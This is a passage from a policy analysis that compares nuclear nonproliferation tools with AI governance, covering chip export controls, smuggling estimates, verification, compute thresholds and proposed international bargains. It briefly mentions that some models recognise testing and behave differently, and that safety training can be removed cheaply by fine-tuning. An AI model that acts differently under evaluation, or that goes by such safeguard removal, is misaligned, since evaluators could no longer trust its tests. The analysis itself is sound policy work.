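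Vaynman and Volpe class civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to tell apart, which complicates Klyman and Piliero's argument. Enrichment plants, for example, can serve either purpose. Nuclear technology's narrow range of uses may have mattered more than any clear line between civilian and military use. By Vaynman and Volpe's definitions, AI has both problems. A data centre training a model for military planning looks much like one training a shopping assistant, and the same building may hold data from banks and hospitals. Vaynman and Volpe set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, so their result describes a serious obstacle but does not rule out an agreement.

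According to Hatz, Hickey (2024) replies that engineers can make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Hickey draws on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a US-Soviet ban on a class of missiles. Arms control agreements can also limit what inspectors learn. Baker recounts that under the New START treaty, inspectors counted the re-entry vehicles on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

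Similar engineering might let a data centre's operator prove how much training was done there without revealing the data or the code. Inspectors could then tell large training runs from small ones, but they still couldn't tell a civilian model from a military one if the only difference was what its users asked it to do. Hickey's reply is therefore more promising for rules on building AI than for rules on using it.

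The overlap between beneficial and dangerous uses of AI means that supply controls block more beneficial uses, but it probably weakens demand-side bargains even more. The NPT could offer reactors as a reward because a reactor is not a bomb, but a powerful general-purpose model may be both the reward and the technology being restricted. A developer could keep the weights and offer access through its own servers, much as a nuclear supplier provides fuel instead of an enrichment plant. The recipient would then depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

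### Chips are the one physical chokepoint

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares the two in detail. Miners and processors turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which plants enrich to a low or high level. Likewise, factories turn raw materials into chips, which data centres use to train models of lower or higher capability. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the match is inexact. A chip processes data much as a centrifuge processes uranium, so it is closer to the equipment than to the material.

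| Feature | Uranium | AI chips | Effect on supply controls for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers | A single company at some steps | Easier |
| Measure of quality | Level of enrichment | Operations per watt, for example | Similar |
| Detection at borders | Gives off radiation | Gives off none | Harder |
| Uses of the end product | Fairly narrow | Very wide | Harder |
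| Copying the end product | Impossible | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Much harder |

The most important difference is that AI models can be copied. A leaked bomb design does limited harm because the builder still needs fissile material. But someone with moderate machine-learning skills who obtains a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive step, and running the model takes far less computing power. Chip controls can restrict who trains a frontier model, but they do little to stop people from using one whose weights are already public.

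AI Frontiers goes further and argues that AI has no input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. It calls the dominance of a few chip companies temporary, since Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up and better algorithms reduce the need for advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that controls on compute may influence when and to whom a capability spreads more than whether it spreads. Koch reached a similar conclusion about nuclear supply controls. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether a delay justifies the drawbacks of the controls.

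Verification is also harder for AI. Inspectors can find tiny traces of nuclear material, but *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) concludes that IAEA-style methods would fail on software. Baker accepts that AI leaves no equivalent traces but proposes checking the hardware. States would declare where their advanced chips are, and inspectors would confirm that the chips were there and that nobody had tampered with them. A mechanism on each chip, such as a tamper-evident log, would help show whether its owner had followed the rules on training. Large data centres are also easier to find than single chips, because they use a lot of power and give off heat.

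Baker's case rests on comparing the likely objections with ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting only large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, though some weaker predecessors missed serious violations.

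The argument depends on a way to check chips without exposing secrets and on an early, incomplete inspection system that governments can build on. Progress on checking chips this way has been slow. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Physical inspections and power monitoring are possible now. On-chip meters that count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would be widespread enough in late 2031 at the earliest.

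Reliance on chips mainly weakens supply-side tools, because chip controls do little to restrict model weights once they have been copied. It also affects demand, because a country that cannot check its rival's promises has more reason to keep racing.

### No clear threshold marks a dangerous model

An inspector can use the same significant quantity of plutonium year after year because physics determines how much a bomb needs. The European Union has set a similar threshold for AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the developer of such a model to assess risks and report serious incidents. But Kamel (2024) argues in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that a significant quantity of compute will always be changing because algorithms keep improving.

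If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years, and will drop below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ about five weeks later. If the requirement falls tenfold a year instead, it will reach the threshold after one year and fall to 10²⁴ operations after two.

Ansari reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has meanwhile doubled about every six months. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models therefore has to keep raising the threshold. One who wants to cover a particular dangerous capability has to keep lowering it, and will eventually cover many ordinary businesses and universities. A single threshold can't serve both aims for long. Training thresholds also miss improvements that come from using more compute when the model runs.

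A threshold can still be useful if regulators use it only to choose which models to test directly. Rost argues that this testing is harder than measuring uranium, because an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, while someone testing an advanced AI system may need to understand tasks the system does better than they do. Tests can show that a model has a capability, but they can't prove that it lacks one. Some models also recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently.

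The missing threshold also weakens demand-side tools. AI Frontiers describes the strategic value of AI as continuous and that of nuclear weapons as binary, since even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position. If a government promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, others will generally know what it has promised, but a promise not to acquire AI has no such clear meaning.

Governments can still promise not to use AI in particular ways. Klyman and Piliero point to the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, although neither could stop the other from having the capability. They propose a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Such a promise restrains use, so it cannot replace a norm against possession if merely having a system is dangerous.

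### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have all pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. In the literature Hatz reviews, researchers see useful functions to borrow, such as setting standards and carrying out inspections, but most also stress the model's limits. Critics cite the problems of software and private developers, and add that AI changes faster than international institutions do and that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

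Afina and Lewis prefer an FDA-like regulator for AI products and an international body that gathers evidence, as the UN's climate panel does. Their technical objection is still persuasive. They also argued in June 2023 that hard evidence for catastrophic risk from AI was lacking, but that argument is weaker now.

The IAEA can report a violation, but sanctions go through the Security Council, where a permanent member can protect an ally. Rost notes that inspectors identified Iran's non-compliance long before serious consequences followed. An AI agency with the same design would have the same enforcement weakness, and it would lack the physical measurements that make the IAEA's findings credible. An agency that checked only chips would keep some of those measurements. It could also start small, as Baker notes that the first IAEA safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors.

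### Supply controls aimed at rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest case for applying nuclear-style supply controls to AI, partly because it relies on mutual threats of sabotage, rather than those controls, to restrain great powers. It proposes that states treat advanced chips like enriched uranium to keep the chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

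Focusing on terrorist groups avoids several objections. No government can realistically offer a terrorist group a security guarantee, so supply controls are the main remaining tool. Rival powers may cooperate on these controls, since both would be at risk from an AI-assisted biological attack. A terrorist group also won't build its own chip industry, so it matters less that large states may eventually build theirs.

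Under the proposed scheme, sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres and compare the chips there with the declared inventory. Unlike uranium, a chip could also carry firmware that estimates its location from signal delays and disables it in the wrong country.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that restricting compute would substantially limit rogue actors, citing a correlation of over 95% between training compute and performance on standard benchmarks. But that correlation concerns people who train models, and a terrorist group could use a model that someone else trained. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this, so they also call for securing model weights and building safeguards against misuse, though neither measure can recall an open-weight model after its release.

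Chip controls could therefore stop a small group from training a frontier model or running huge numbers of copies, but not from using an older model that anyone can download. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the time gained to build defences with the more powerful computing that governments can still control.

### Whether the analogy is useful despite the differences

Hatz defends the analogy partly by arguing that we learn something from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but by that standard any comparison is useful, whether the match is good or bad. Hatz also limited the 43 works to those that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain for insights about AI and engaged enough with a nuclear case or theory, so writers who thought there was nothing to learn were less likely to be included.

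The nuclear comparison should be judged by what it adds to studying AI alone. It adds little about copied weights, since anyone who understands software can see the problem. It adds more about inspections. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, which is a reason to start an imperfect AI inspection system before governments agree on a good one.

It also helps in judging proposals to share safety technology. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to do this, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Ding (2024), as summarised by Hatz, studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.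 AI safety technology would probably be easiest to share if it were simple enough to hand over without explaining how the rest of the system works.

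## What AI chip controls and proposed bargains have shown so far

The American controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022, are the closest thing to a real test of nuclear-style supply controls on AI. Researchers have also designed several demand-side bargains that would reward countries for holding back, but none is in force, so that approach has had no comparable test.

### Four years of changing rules

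The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has both tightened and loosened the chip rules since 2022.

- In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China.
- A year later BIS changed the measurements that decide whether a chip is restricted. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes this as closing loopholes.
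- In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
- In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The next month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents.
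- On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they need licences to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate.
- On 19 November 2026 BIS began to restrict remote access to chips as well as shipments.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. For the four years before the rule, Chinese companies that couldn't import a chip could often rent one abroad. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

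The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment had warned that largely lifting controls on countries other than China would let large-scale smuggling continue, while overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets.

### How many chips reached China

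Researchers usually count chips in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this number is a chip's peak operations per second divided by those of an H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100.

The best estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch's median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power. Epoch's figures imply that China got about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, so the smuggled share could be from about a fifth to more than half.

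Other evidence points to a large smuggling trade. CNAS (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, and Epoch says only that the difference is consistent with smuggling. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher figure, with restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts having reached China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for about a million of them.

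Prosecutors have caught a small part of this smuggling. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch's median estimate. On 3 December 2026, US senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

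Rented chips may matter more than smuggled ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is about the same as Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips, and the upper figure is more than four times all the computing power inside China. The cloud companies may know the true number, but they don't publish it.

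These ranges show that chip flows are tracked far less precisely than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors look for a few missing kilograms of plutonium, while the low and high estimates for chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents for smuggling and by more than 8 million for renting. Chip controls can still slow a country down without an accurate count of what gets through, but they can't assure anyone that the country is staying within a limit.

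### How many chips China makes

China gets far fewer AI chips from its own factories than from imports. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia made less powerful to stay under the export limits.

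IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips to China, mostly H200s. They would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026, which implies Chinese output of around 250,000 H200-equivalents. Sellers must certify that the exports won't leave American customers short, but the change in US policy could still have added far more to China's supply in 2026 than Chinese factories did.

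### Why models escape a control on hardware

Chip controls restrict training, so they do little about a model whose weights are already public. One developer with enough chips can therefore defeat the controls for all the others by publishing its model's weights.

The usual example of the limits of export controls is DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 while under American export restrictions. DeepSeek claimed that R1 rivalled the leading proprietary models at a fraction of the cost. Gomes concludes that export controls alone can't stop highly capable models from emerging. R1 is weaker evidence that chips don't matter than it is for Gomes's conclusion, because DeepSeek trained its base model on Nvidia H800s, which it could have bought legally before BIS tightened the limits in 2023.

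Many published models are now small enough to run on an ordinary computer, where no cloud provider can see what the user does with them. Users can also undo a model's safety training cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to both an open-weight model and a closed one. For the closed model, it took ten examples and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the problem isn't unique to open weights. But nobody can disable a downloaded model the way a closed model's developer can shut a user's account.

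A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training a new model on the old one's answers. This technique, called distillation, still takes some chips, but it spares the developer much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have put some model weights under export control, but the November 2026 rule formally removed that provision. American supply controls therefore now focus more on hardware, even as copying has become a more obvious way around them.

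Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that if governments control only chips, progress will continue through better algorithms and data. He cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, a number any university could own. However, several of the most important innovations work differently at large scale, and testing those takes many more chips. A chip shortage therefore probably slows algorithmic progress but doesn't stop it.

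### Whether the controls have delayed China

If the aim was to deny China advanced AI, the controls have failed. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. The more plausible case for the controls is that they delayed China, the same effect Koch found for nuclear supply controls.

It is hard to say how long the controls have delayed Chinese AI development. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones. The controls account for the whole gap if Chinese models would otherwise have drawn level, but for none of it if they would have been six months behind anyway because American companies started earlier and had more money. The gap looks the same in both cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the United States had never restricted chips.

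Scholars of nuclear proliferation had a similar problem, but they could compare many countries over several decades. The chip controls have had one main target for four years. During that time the rules kept changing, about a third of the target's computing power may have been smuggled, and an unknown amount was rented.

The H200 decision might partly test how much extra chips matter. If they matter a great deal, the gap should narrow some months after large shipments arrive. But BIS restricted remote access later in the same year, which works against that narrowing, so the result will be hard to interpret. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond to the November rule by moving training to China and running the finished models abroad. It also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, so the rule is having at least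 some effect.

### Bargains for countries that hold back

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) uses "supply" and "demand" differently from the proliferation literature. Supply of governance means how able governments are to control an input such as chips, and demand for governance means how willing they are to accept rules. The paper's proposal, NPT+, is nevertheless close to the nuclear model, and much of it is demand-side in the proliferation sense.

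Under NPT+, a few powers would keep the most advanced AI and stop it from spreading further, agree on norms for using it, and compensate everyone else. The excluded countries could get the economic benefits by using models on the owners' servers, and they might also get security guarantees. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this would be easier to negotiate than limits on the great powers, partly because cheating would matter less, just as the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changed the balance of power much less than the first did.

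They also expect the great powers to undermine such a regime because their companies will want to sell to the excluded countries. The H200 decision looks like an early case, though no treaty existed yet. The United States relaxed its own control in return for a quarter of the revenue.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition that would start with the United States and its allies, which dominate the chip supply chain. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep chips and high-risk models from countries that did not join. Countries that joined could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training for local staff, and cash. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software.

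The rewards have to be generous but hard for a country to keep if it leaves the agreement. Chips and model weights stay with the country after it leaves. Access through a server avoids this problem but makes the country dependent on the supplier. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the benefits, and notes that many in the Global South think the IAEA's benefit-sharing has fallen short.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would reward countries with chips for regulating frontier AI properly. An international agency would check each country's regulation, and members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that passed. New generations of chips appear so quickly that stockpiles soon go out of date, so a country would have to keep complying to keep up. The current controls don't offer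 China more chips in return for making its AI safer.

Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling, algorithms that need less computing power, and domestic chips. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was relatively small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Epoch's later estimate suggests he was wrong about smuggling. His judgement about self-sufficiency also deserves some caution, because American officials in the 1940s were similarly confident about Soviet uranium.

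All of these bargains now face competition from free models. If a country can download a Chinese model that is a few months behind the frontier, supervised access to an American one offers only that small lead. The reward would have to be much better than the free alternative, or include something a download can't provide, such as chips or security. CNAS (2025) recommends a version of this without a treaty, giving other countries access to useful AI applications, which would reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own. This is a demand-side measure, though its other stated purpose is to make the United States the preferred AI partner.

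AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes nearly the opposite of NPT+. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and everyone delays superintelligence until 2040. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power.

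In nuclear terms, Plan A accepts horizontal proliferation to limit vertical proliferation. It directly addresses the demand for a lead, since a company gains little by racing if its rivals can read its research. It also addresses the complaint that a club of owners is unfair. But many more companies would hold dangerous systems, and each would have to be watched. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. The historical record is also discouraging, since Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

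### Who wanted restraint in 2026

Some of the strongest demand for restraint has come from people who build frontier AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call to slow down. This fits the idea that companies will accept limits if their competitors face them too, but established companies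 may also support rules because they can protect them from new ones. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

The American government has been much less interested. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Its position matters more than the letter because an international bargain would need American support.

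The United States and China have discussed chips mainly as a matter of trade and security. ABC News links the H200 decision to Trump's meeting with President Xi in October 2025, where they discussed Chinese purchases of American chips. A year later, the remote-access rule came out the week Trump was due to visit China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales and preparing for a Chinese response. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) also reports that the rule came ahead of talks with Xi.

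China published its own plan for global AI governance in July 2025, and O'Keefe saw some early openness in Beijing to preventing a catastrophe. Both fall well short of a promise to limit its own models. Neither government seems to have offered the other anything in return for restraint in AI development, so the record can't show whether such an offer would work.

### Whether denial makes China want its own chips

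A supply control can raise demand for the thing it restricts, because the target learns it can't rely on foreign suppliers. Huawei's plans fit this, since it aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips after making a reported 200,000 in 2024. The controls also help Huawei commercially by keeping out the competitor its customers prefer.

On the other hand, China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. Its "Made in China 2025" programme, announced in 2015, treated chips as a priority. Chinese companies have also kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed large orders for the weakened versions, and the scale of smuggling suggests that many buyers would rather take a legal risk than use Chinese ones.

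The two sets of evidence are partly about different actors. The Chinese government wants independence, while Chinese companies want the best chips they can get. Denial probably didn't create the government's wish, but it gives companies a reason to go along with it and buy chips they would otherwise avoid. Nobody can say how much this has sped up Chinese chipmakers, for the same reason that nobody can measure the delay to Chinese models.

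Selling chips has the opposite effects. It weakens China's case for building a domestic chip industry but strengthens Chinese AI right away. Nuclear suppliers face a similar choice when they sell reactor fuel to discourage a country from enriching its own uranium. But the fuel can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and the supplier can attach conditions to the sale. A few buyers of American nuclear technology, such as the United Arab Emirates, have promised not to enrich uranium at all, while most need American consent before they enrich material that the United States supplied. By contrast, an H200 can help train a frontier model, and the January 2026 rule doesn't require China to stop making chips.
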